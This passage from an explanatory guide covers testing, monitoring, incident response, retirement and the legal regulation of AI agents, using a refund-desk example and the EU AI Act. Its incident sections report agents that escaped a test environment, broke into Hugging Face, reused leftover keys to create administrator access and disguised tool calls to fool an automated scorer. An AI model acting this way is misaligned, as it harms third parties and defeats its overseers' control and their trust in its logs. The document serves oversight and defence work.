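| Incident | Number of affected refunds, and whether it is growing | A confirmed pattern of wrong payments | An incident lead, with staff who contact customers |
| Retirement | Remaining credentials, scheduled jobs and memories | Any use of the old agent's access | The security team |

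### Baseline tests

Before release, engineers run the agent on old requests in a simulated shop. A run passes only if the agent reaches the right outcome by the right procedure, since silent errors would otherwise count as successes. The engineers also have to check the expected answers, because test sets contain mistakes too.

Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without a fault. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n faultless runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

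(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. By this "rule of three", 300 runs without a failure indicate, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. One failure in the 300 raises that bound to about 1.6%. At a desk that handles 1,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate still means ten failures a day.

The bound holds only for requests like those in the test. If the 300 runs cover six kinds of case with 50 runs each, the bound for any one kind is 6%. The shop might therefore run more tests on cases that the agent should escalate, where a mistake means the shop pays out money it didn't owe. If the engineers repair a fault and rerun the same 300 requests, a perfect score proves little, because they have fitted the agent to those requests.

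OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It discusses the limits of each, including the risk that a model recognises a fixed test. A shop can reduce that risk by testing with real past requests, including their spelling mistakes and missing details. The shop should also record what normal work looks like, such as the share of requests that the agent escalates, as a baseline for later checks.

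### Limited release

At first the agent can work in the background. It proposes a refund, while a colleague who hasn't seen the proposal decides and pays. After a few hundred requests, the manager compares the proposals with the colleague's decisions and looks into every disagreement, since the colleague will sometimes be wrong.

Next, the agent might handle 5% of requests alone, with a cap of €50 per refund. At 1,000 requests a day, that is 50 runs a day, so collecting 300 takes six days. A two-day trial would be too short, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

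Limited use can reveal problems that tests missed. The blog thezvi quotes OpenAI staff on one such case, in which the company found problems with an unreleased model during internal use and took the popular system down for further testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

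Customers' reactions are evidence too. OpenAI's alignment blog describes how reasoning models can read real conversations for signs that a model didn't help, even when the users hadn't noticed anything wrong. If a customer writes back to ask about a promised voucher, the shop learns of a false promise that its payment records would never show.

### Rules and drift tests

Once the agent is live, the simplest monitor is a rule, such as "no payment without an eligibility check". A rule is exact, takes little compute, and can block a payment before it goes through, but it covers only the cases an engineer thought of.

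Other changes break no rule in any single run. Suppose that the agent escalated 30% of requests in the baseline period and handles 1,000 a week. Chance alone makes the weekly number of escalations vary, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5

A control chart raises an alert when the weekly number of escalations is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, here below 257 or above 343. An engineer would therefore investigate a week with 230 escalations. The agent may have started paying too readily, or the shop may have had fewer late requests.

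A normally distributed measure crosses these limits by chance about once in 370 weeks. But if the shop tracks 20 independent measures, one of them will cross by chance about every 19 weeks. The shop should also compare each week with the fixed baseline, not with the week before. If the escalation rate falls by half a percentage point a week, neighbouring weeks look similar, but the rate drops below the lower baseline limit in about the ninth week.

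To compare a whole mix of requests, analysts often use the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the baseline share of category i and aᵢ its current share. If requests were half electronics and half clothing and are now 30% and 70%, the index is 0.17. By convention, values above 0.1 deserve a look and values above 0.25 indicate a major change.

Drift tests work without known correct answers, so the shop can run them on everything. For the same reason, they can't show whether a change is harmful, and they miss any fault that was already in the baseline.

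### Judges that read the run

A language model can check things that are hard to write as rules. Mohammadi measured how well this works on 400 runs of the simulated refund desk. A hundred runs were correct, and the other 300 each contained one planted fault, with 50 faults of each of six types. Of the 300 faults, 175 were silent. A model with 14 billion weights judged the runs in two ways. In one, it read only the request and the final reply. In the other, it read every step and was told to check each one against the procedure.

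| | Request and reply only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Silent faults flagged | 45% | 77% |
| Faults that changed the outcome flagged | 84% | 98% |
| Clean runs flagged | 33% | 0% |

Most of the 45% reflects how often the judge flags runs whether or not they contain a fault. Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from, and the reply-only judge flagged the silent faults only about five percentage points more often than their clean versions. When the fault didn't change the reply, the judge received the same text both times. A smaller model had the same problem to an extreme degree, flagging 99% of the faults and all of the clean runs.

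The judge that read every step caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it rarely checked the reply itself. It caught an invented voucher all eight times, but caught three other invented promises in only one of 42 runs. In one case it accepted a claim that the agent had cancelled the customer's subscription, although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. Taking a majority vote of three readings by the same model tripled the time and brought no measurable gain, because the readings mostly missed the same faults.

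Eight simple rules did quite well in comparison. They caught every fault of four types but none of the other two, and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that required the tool calls to follow a fixed order. It caught all 50 faults of one of the two types the others had missed, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed. In most of these, the agent had escalated more than once, which is untidy but doesn't trigger a payment.

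### How false alarms add up

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty. At a working desk faults are much rarer, so false alarms make up more of the alerts. Precision is the share of flagged runs that really are faulty:

precision = du / (du + q(1 − u))

Here u is the share of all runs that are faulty, d is the share of faulty runs that the monitor flags, and q is the share of clean runs that it flags. Mohammadi calculates precision for u = 5%, using detection rates for all faults, silent or not. The rates were 61% for the reply-only judge and 86% for the judge that read every step. With u at 5%, 500 of 10,000 runs would be faulty.

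| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | 307 | 3,135 | 9% |
| Every step, at the observed rates | 428 | 0 | 100% |
| Every step, at the upper bound for false alarms | 428 | 344 | 55% |

The last row is needed because the judge could still raise false alarms after 100 clean runs without one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the false alarm rate at 3%. Mohammadi uses a slightly wider two-sided interval and gets 3.6%. To know whether the precision is nearer 55% or 100%, the shop would have to test the judge on many more clean runs.

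Both models in the test were small, and the faults were artificial. Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-weight model handle 60 requests as the agent. The rules and an outcome check found 13 failures, all runs that had stopped too early. In new runs of the two set-ups, the judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of these failures, and the judge that read every step flagged 6. But the reply-only judge also raised more false alarms, flagging 18 of the other 47 runs, while the judge that read every step flagged 4. Stronger models would probably do better, but a shop shouldn't choose a monitor based only on tests with artificial faults.

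### What a random sample adds

If people read only the flagged runs, they learn how many alarms are false but nothing about the faults the monitor missed. To learn about those faults, the shop also needs to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

Suppose the monitor flags 428 of 10,000 runs and all of them are faulty. A colleague then reads 200 of the other 9,572 and finds two faults. This suggests that the monitor missed about 96 faults and caught roughly 82%. But two faults are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval runs from about 10 missed faults to about 340. The colleague should also read these runs without seeing the monitor's verdict.

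### Cost, delay and privacy

Mohammadi's step-reading judge took about ten seconds per run on one workstation, or 29 hours for 10,000 runs. The staff time needed to read flagged runs can cost far more. If 5% of runs were faulty and each flagged run took five minutes to read, staff would spend 287 hours on runs flagged by the reply-only judge and 36 hours on those flagged by the step-reading judge. If only one run in a thousand were faulty and the average loss per faulty run were €12, losses across the 10,000 runs would total €120. At the upper bound for false alarms, the step-reading judge would still flag about 370 runs, and the 31 hours spent reading them would cost more than they could save. The case for monitoring would then depend on harms not included in the refund total, such as customers whom the agent wrongly turns away.

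Slow detection also costs money. Suppose the agent stops deducting the restocking fee and overpays ten customers an hour by €12 each. An alert after 30 minutes limits the loss to €60, and one after 24 hours limits it to €2,880. A check before each payment could prevent any loss, but every customer would wait for it, and each false alarm would delay a correct refund.

Monitoring also exposes customers' data. A rule needs only the order number, the amounts and the record of the check. A model that reads every step also reads the complaint and the photo, and if another company runs that model, there is another copy of the data to protect. For payments, applying rules to every run is clearly worth the small loss of privacy. Having a model read every conversation about delivery times is harder to justify, because a random sample would probably be enough.

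### Several layers at OpenAI

Large developers deal with the cost by arranging monitors in layers. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that in March 2026 the company's system reviewed sessions after they ended. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' tool calls and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find.

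Layered monitoring reduces the number of steps people have to review. Suppose a probe passes on 1% of a million steps, a reviewer passes on 5% of those, and an investigative agent passes on 10% of those. People then have to look at only 50 steps. But the layers' misses also add up. If each layer passes on 90% of the real problems that reach it, people see only about 73% of them. Letting any layer raise an alert on its own would reduce the misses but bring back many of the false alarms.

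OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits some current traffic, and has people try to get around the monitors. Outside researchers who tested the system from within the company found gaps. OpenAI also considers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing, which is a concern for any monitor that relies on readable reasoning.

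### When the model or a tool changes

Change control means treating every change to the model, the instructions, the tools or their descriptions as a new version that has to pass the tests again. Engineers keep the old version ready so that they can switch back. If the shop rents its model, the provider may change it without notice, so the shop should ask for a fixed version and run a small set of tests every day even if it gets one.

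Suppose the old version fails on 12 of 600 test requests (2%) and the new one on 24 of 600 (4%). The usual test divides the difference by the variation to be expected if both versions had the pooled rate of 3%:

z = (0.04 − 0.02) / √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/600 + 1/600)) ≈ 2.03

If the two versions were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, so the update has probably made the agent worse. With 4 and 8 failures in 200 requests each, the failure rates would still be 2% and 4%, but z would be 1.17, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time. That result wouldn't show that the update is safe, because the 95% interval would still include an increase of five percentage points.

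The engineers can learn more from the same 600 requests by running both versions on all of them. Suppose both versions fail on six requests, only the old one fails on another six, and only the new one fails on 18. If the versions were equally reliable, the 24 requests on which they differ should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would have a probability of about 2%. The engineers can also read the 18 runs where only the new version failed and find out what went wrong.

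Monitors need change control too. Mohammadi ran the reply-only judge again two months later, with the same model and prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model. The verdict changed on 111 of the 400 runs, and the number of clean runs flagged fell from 33 to 23. If a shop updated this software on the same day as its agent, it would see fewer alerts and might well conclude that the agent had improved. It is safer to change one thing at a time and retest the monitor on a saved set of runs.

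### An incident at the refund desk

Suppose a monitoring rule flags a payment at 10:40 one morning because it was made without an eligibility check. Within minutes, the engineer on call finds two more. All three payments came from agent runs that had retrieved the same saved note, "skip the check".

1. The engineer withdraws the agent's permission to pay. It can still look up orders and escalate, so customers still get an answer.
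2. The engineer copies the traces, the memory and the version records before anyone cleans up.
3. The incident lead searches for every run that retrieved the note, including runs that no monitor flagged.
4. Engineers delete the note and find out how it got there, while refund staff correct the payments and contact customers.
5. The agent returns through a limited release, with the incident added to its tests.

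The engineer must be able to take the first step without calling a meeting, because waiting for certainty can cost the shop far more than stopping payments for an hour by mistake.

The later steps take longer. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether the planned remedies address the root cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that a narrower one could supply the basic facts sooner. At the refund desk, deleting the note would stop the unchecked payments, but the root cause is whatever allowed the agent to save a temporary fault as a permanent rule.

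### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detects suspicious activity. Responders trace it to the test but advise that there is no need to stop it |
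| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of an internal software service late the night before. OpenAI finds that agents have compromised the service, takes it offline and revokes their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by unknown agents |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
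| 20 July | OpenAI finds credentials that match those taken from Hugging Face, and stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Detection failed here mainly because people didn't act on what the monitors had found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals, and Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In May, an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but in early July the incident response leaders still didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own systems.

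Hugging Face's own monitoring worked better, but it was slow. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the intrusion to a language model that sorts security alerts and to the correlation of several signals. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later account, in which several systems produced signals during the attack but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

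OpenAI believes that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that this monitor wasn't running at the time, so the incident is no evidence that such monitoring fails. OpenAI's estimate is only weak evidence that it works, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. An alert also wouldn't have been enough if responders had again decided to let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, CyberScoop reports, staff get an alert within 30 minutes and work pauses automatically if the problem isn't resolved. This addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than a better detector would.

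### Reconstructing what happened

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to review. The commercial models it tried first refused because the attack logs looked like an attack. So it ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. A firm that expects to investigate incidents this way should have such a model ready beforehand.

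Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of the analysis at roughly $400,000 in model use. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to let AI read most of it and couldn't be sure how reliable those readings were.

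The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had disguised some of their tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not the investigators. The investigators found only small cases, but they might have missed better disguises. Keeping a log out of the agent's reach is therefore more important than making it detailed. The investigators also had no access to the main model, as Henry notes, so they couldn't rerun it to test their explanations.

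In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and came with six reports from the previous six months.

### Retirement

When the shop replaces its refund agent, it has to do more than switch off the harness. The agent's access tokens work until the services that accept them cancel them. Scheduled jobs may restart the agent, and a payment may still be waiting for the bank's reply.

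According to OpenAI's report, on 19 July agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to create new administrator access. Revoking a password does little if someone can still use a surviving key to create another. Complete inventories are also hard to achieve. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work involving the family of models was shut down, but it then found one more version in use on 29 July.

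At the refund desk, staff first stop new requests to the agent and take over its open cases. The security team then revokes all the agent's tokens at the payment service, the order database and any outside tool, and replaces passwords the agent shared with other programs. It checks this by trying the old credentials, which should all fail. For some months afterwards, any attempt to use them should raise an alert, because either somebody has stolen them or a forgotten program still depends on the agent.

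Stored memory needs a decision for each kind of content:

| Stored item | At retirement |
|---|---|
| Customer preferences, such as replies in German | Move to the customer record if the shop still needs them, otherwise delete |
| Lessons from earlier runs | Test with the new agent on old requests, and keep only those that help |
| Claims without a source, such as "waive the fee for this customer" | Delete, after copying any that a dispute turns on |
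| Traces of disputed refunds | Lock, and delete when the dispute is over |
| Summaries, search indexes and backups | Delete, or give them a fixed expiry date |

Handing the whole memory store to the new agent, though easier, would also pass on any false claim a customer had planted. IEEE's *Agentic AI* describes persistent memory as a target for attack that survives the session, and an inherited store also survives the agent. Deleting everything on the old agent's last day would be just as careless, since a customer may contest a refund weeks later.

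The shop faces the same choice with the agent's saved versions. After the incident, OpenAI moved all copies of its research model to restricted storage instead of erasing them, which keeps the evidence and prevents ordinary use. A shop that rents its model can't do this, because the provider may withdraw it at any time. It should replay any disputed runs while the old model is still available and save the results with the traces.

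## What laws and standards require

An organization that logs every run and retests its agent after every update is mostly following good practice rather than meeting a legal requirement. Binding law carries penalties. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, and government guidance on agents consists mostly of recommendations.

The most detailed binding rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which covers companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. The EU amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), mainly to give companies more time to comply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

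### When an agent counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act has no category for agents. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. The list includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

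An agent's autonomy doesn't affect its classification. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while an agent that can delete a company's database is not, unless it serves a listed purpose. (The European Commission must consider autonomy when it adds new uses to the list.)

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications and has an agent read the CVs, verify degrees through an outside service and recommend 50 people for interview. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format, but never systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal details is profiling. The screening agent is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

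The refund desk isn't on the list, but small additions could change that. If the agent also decided which customers may pay in instalments, it would be assessing their credit. If the shop had an AI system score its staff on how many wrong refunds they catch, that system would evaluate workers, which also falls under employment.

### Which dates apply

| Date | What starts or ends |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
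| 2 August 2026 | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Older systems lose their extra time to mark generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

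The July amendment postponed the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems, but not the separate chapter on monitoring after release, incident reporting and explanations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, for example, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant could use it before then.

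High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employer could buy a screening agent in November 2027 and keep it exempt from most of the rules by not changing its design significantly. The Act doesn't specify whether a new underlying model or an extra tool counts as a significant change. The exemption also gives companies a reason to delay improvements.

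### What the duties mean for a screening agent

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Here the company that built the screening agent is the provider, and the employer is the deployer.

The provider must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. One way is to test the agent on 400 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnic background. Suppose the agent treats both applications alike in 358 pairs, shortlists only the applicant from one background in 30 and only the applicant from the other in 12. If background made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

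If invented applications aren't enough, the amended Act lets both provider and employer use real data on ethnic origin for this purpose, under strict conditions. For example, no other party may access the data. An employer whose agent runs on another company's servers can still do the test by sending the agent only the applications and comparing the results with the ethnic-origin data on its own machines.

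These data rules apply to the data sets used for training and testing, but not to the documents an agent retrieves or the notes it saves while working. If the screening agent reads last year's job description, the closest rule is the deployer's duty to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative.

Before release, the provider must test the agent against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. For instance, the provider could require that background change the result in fewer than 2% of pairs. The instructions for the employer must state the accuracy measured in the tests and the known circumstances that reduce it. The agent must perform consistently throughout its life cycle and resist errors and attacks, such as a CV with hidden instructions to recommend the applicant.

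The agent must also log events automatically, but the Act doesn't list what an agent's log should contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the duty, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody exercised. The Act's wording is too general to settle whether this is right. Still, recording whether the recruiter opened any of the rejected applications would take little effort, and the information would be hard to reconstruct later.

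The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A shop that deletes an agent's messages and reasoning after 90 days would therefore have to keep them longer if the agent is high-risk and those texts are part of its logs. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system, monitor its operation, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

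Human oversight has to match the agent's risks and level of autonomy. Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the agent, and must be able to halt it "in a safe state". A safe halt is harder to define for an agent than for a machine. If the agent has already sent half of its rejections, a safe state also requires a plan for the applicants who received them. The Act also expects overseers to remember that people tend to rely too much on automated output, although awareness alone doesn't make their approval effective.

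After release, the provider must follow a written plan for collecting and reviewing experience with the agent. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties begin, to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

The provider must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner for deaths or widespread harm. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so illegal discrimination by the agent could qualify. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause. It should therefore save the faulty version before repairing it.

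If the decision significantly harms an applicant, they can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. A useful explanation might be that the agent found no driving licence in the CV, the job requires one, and the recruiter rejected everyone without one. The employer could test this explanation by running the application again with a licence added.

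The EU's data protection law already gives people an equivalent right when a decision with serious effects is fully automated. According to an analysis from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, the new right is likely to have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the old one and covers only high-risk systems. In the screening agent's case, however, the new right also applies when a recruiter makes the decision based on the agent's output.

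### Dividing responsibility

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models inside most agents, have duties that apply however the models are used. They must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law firm Steptoe stresses in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the July amendment did not postpone these obligations.

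A developer can meet all of these requirements without knowing whether its model ranks job applicants fairly. Checking this falls to the companies further along the supply chain.

| Company | Role in the Act | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation and information for builders |
| Agent builder | Provider of a high-risk system | The design, testing and monitoring of the whole agent |
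| Employer | Deployer | Proper use, oversight, input data and logs |
| Degree-checking service | Supplier of a tool | Information and help, under a written agreement with the builder |

The employer can become the provider by changing an agent's purpose to a high-risk one. This happens if it instructs a general-purpose office agent to rank applicants. The employer then takes on the provider's duties, even if all it did was write a prompt.

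Under the amended Act, the original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably put this prohibition in their terms, and an employer that ignores it will have to prove without the provider's help that the agent complies.

Tool suppliers have a similar exception. The builder and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and access the builder needs, unless the supplier offers the tool to the public under a free and open-source licence. This protects volunteers from legal duties they couldn't meet, but it also means the builder has to check such tools itself, including whether their descriptions match the code.

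Suppose the degree-checking service changes its software and starts returning "not found" for foreign degrees. The agent rejects 60 qualified people before anyone notices. The builder is responsible for the whole agent, including its tools, and should have detected the change. The employer should have noticed that the shortlist no longer contained any foreign graduates. The service's obligations to them depend largely on the written agreement. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that deployers often dismiss their own duties as "the vendor's job".

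Supervision is also divided. If one company makes both the model and the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises it. If the agent's builder uses another company's model, a national authority supervises the builder. In both cases, a national authority supervises the employer. Breaches of most of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The amendment extended these fines to companies that fail to cooperate with one another as required.

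The fines don't compensate the 60 applicants. Compensation depends on contracts, discrimination law and other liability rules. In 2024, a US court allowed Mobley v. Workday to proceed on the claim that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). If that theory succeeds, applicants could sue the vendor as well as the employer.

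### The refund desk

The AI Act requires little of the refund desk. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and a notice at the start of the conversation would be enough. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The shop must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Act no longer requires a particular level of understanding.

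Ordinary law matters more. Blycha and colleagues cite Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 case in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Likewise, if the refund agent promises a customer €120, the shop can't claim that the agent is responsible for the promise.

The shop's written policy may be the larger problem. People who buy online in the EU can usually withdraw within 14 days and get the full price back, less any value the goods lost through excessive handling, so a flat 10% restocking fee on a nine-day-old order would probably be illegal. An agent could follow that policy exactly, keep complete logs, and still refund every such customer too little.

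### Standards and national guidance

Standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into tests and documents. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a company following one meets the duties that the standard covers. Delays to these standards were among the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

International standards from ISO and IEC don't create this presumption by themselves. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate shows that the company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but it doesn't show that the company's agent makes the right decisions. The ISO/IEC 5259 series, published in 2024 and 2025, covers data quality for machine learning and helps in choosing measures of accuracy or completeness.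 ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, was still a draft in 2025.

Guidance specific to agents is more concrete about permissions. The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI, for its public agencies, calls for least-privilege access, continuous monitoring and actions that people can audit and roll back. It lists payments among the sensitive actions that a person should approve in advance, so an agency following it would not let an agent issue refunds without approval. Requiring every task to be reversible is unrealistic for payments and messages, which is a good reason for a person to approve them first.

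Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and data from the start, give it an identity linked to a responsible person or department, specify when people must approve its actions, and release it gradually while monitoring it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent standards in early 2026. In its first documents, NIST asked companies how to identify agents, authorise their actions and trace those actions to a person, but imposed no requirements.

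The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, monitoring during operation and the ability to interrupt an agent. These principles have no legal force. Bengio and colleagues write that some practices are well established, while others, especially for groups of agents and their supply chains, are still research problems. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and they want companies to have stronger incentives to use these methods.

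The table lists the main requirements with evidence that an agent's builder or user could show an auditor. "High-risk" marks duties that apply only to high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, these duties apply in practice from December 2027.

| Requirement | Source | Legal force | Technical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good data | AI Act, Article 10; ISO/IEC 5259 | High-risk; voluntary | Records of origin, error checks, paired applications |
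| Logs | Articles 12 and 26; ISO/IEC 24970 | High-risk; voluntary | Traces with versions and approvals, kept six months or more |
| Information for deployers | Article 13 | High-risk | Instructions with measured error rates and known failures |
| Human oversight | Article 14 | High-risk | Stop tests, records of overrides, share of planted errors caught |
| Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | High-risk | Repeated runs against preset thresholds, simulated attacks |
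| Monitoring and incident reports | Articles 72 and 73 | High-risk | Monitoring plan, drift checks, saved versions |
| Explanation of a decision | Article 86 | High-risk | The rule and facts applied, tested by replay |
| Notice that a system is AI | Article 50 | Binding now | The notice that customers see |
| Identity and limited permissions | Singapore's framework, Bengio and colleagues | Guidance | Separate credentials for each agent, tests of blocked actions |
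| Management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Audit certificate |

### Whether the rules fit systems that keep changing

Critics argue that laws like the AI Act are written for a fixed product. In this model, a provider declares a system's purpose, tests it and releases it, and later changes are exceptions, but an agent may acquire new tools, memories and tasks every week. Blycha and colleagues go further, arguing that existing legal institutions can't manage autonomous agents, because courts work slowly and after the fact. Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority.

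The Act's wording allows for AI systems that change. It defines them as operating with "varying levels of autonomy" and says they may adapt after deployment. It requires risk management to be continuous over the whole life cycle and oversight to match the level of autonomy. The Air Canada case shows that a tribunal can hold a company responsible for its software's statements without any special law on agents. Blycha and colleagues themselves argue that an agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse the company that deploys it, since harm of that general kind is foreseeable.

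The duties are general enough to cover agents, but the classification that triggers them fits agents less well. It depends on a stated purpose, and users can give a general-purpose agent a new purpose in one sentence. An employee who asks an office agent to "pick the best five of these CVs" may make the employer the provider of a high-risk system without anyone noticing.

Safety engineering offers a partial answer. Al-Refai and colleagues describe how engineers define the conditions an automated vehicle is designed for, detect when it has left them and switch it to a safe fallback. An agent's provider could similarly declare the tasks, tools and permissions it has tested, and have the harness block anything else. The provider would then have to test each new tool before the agent could use it. Customers would lose some of the flexibility they bought the agent for, and the harness would still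 have to detect a forbidden task when a user described it in unusual words.

The problem is harder when agents from different companies act together. If the employer's agent negotiates a start date with an applicant's agent and they misunderstand each other, each company's log may show that its own agent stayed within its permissions. Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that links every agent to a responsible person or company, with legal limits that software checks before each action. They list empirical validation among the open questions. A registry could identify whom to sue, but a court would still have to decide which company should bear the loss.
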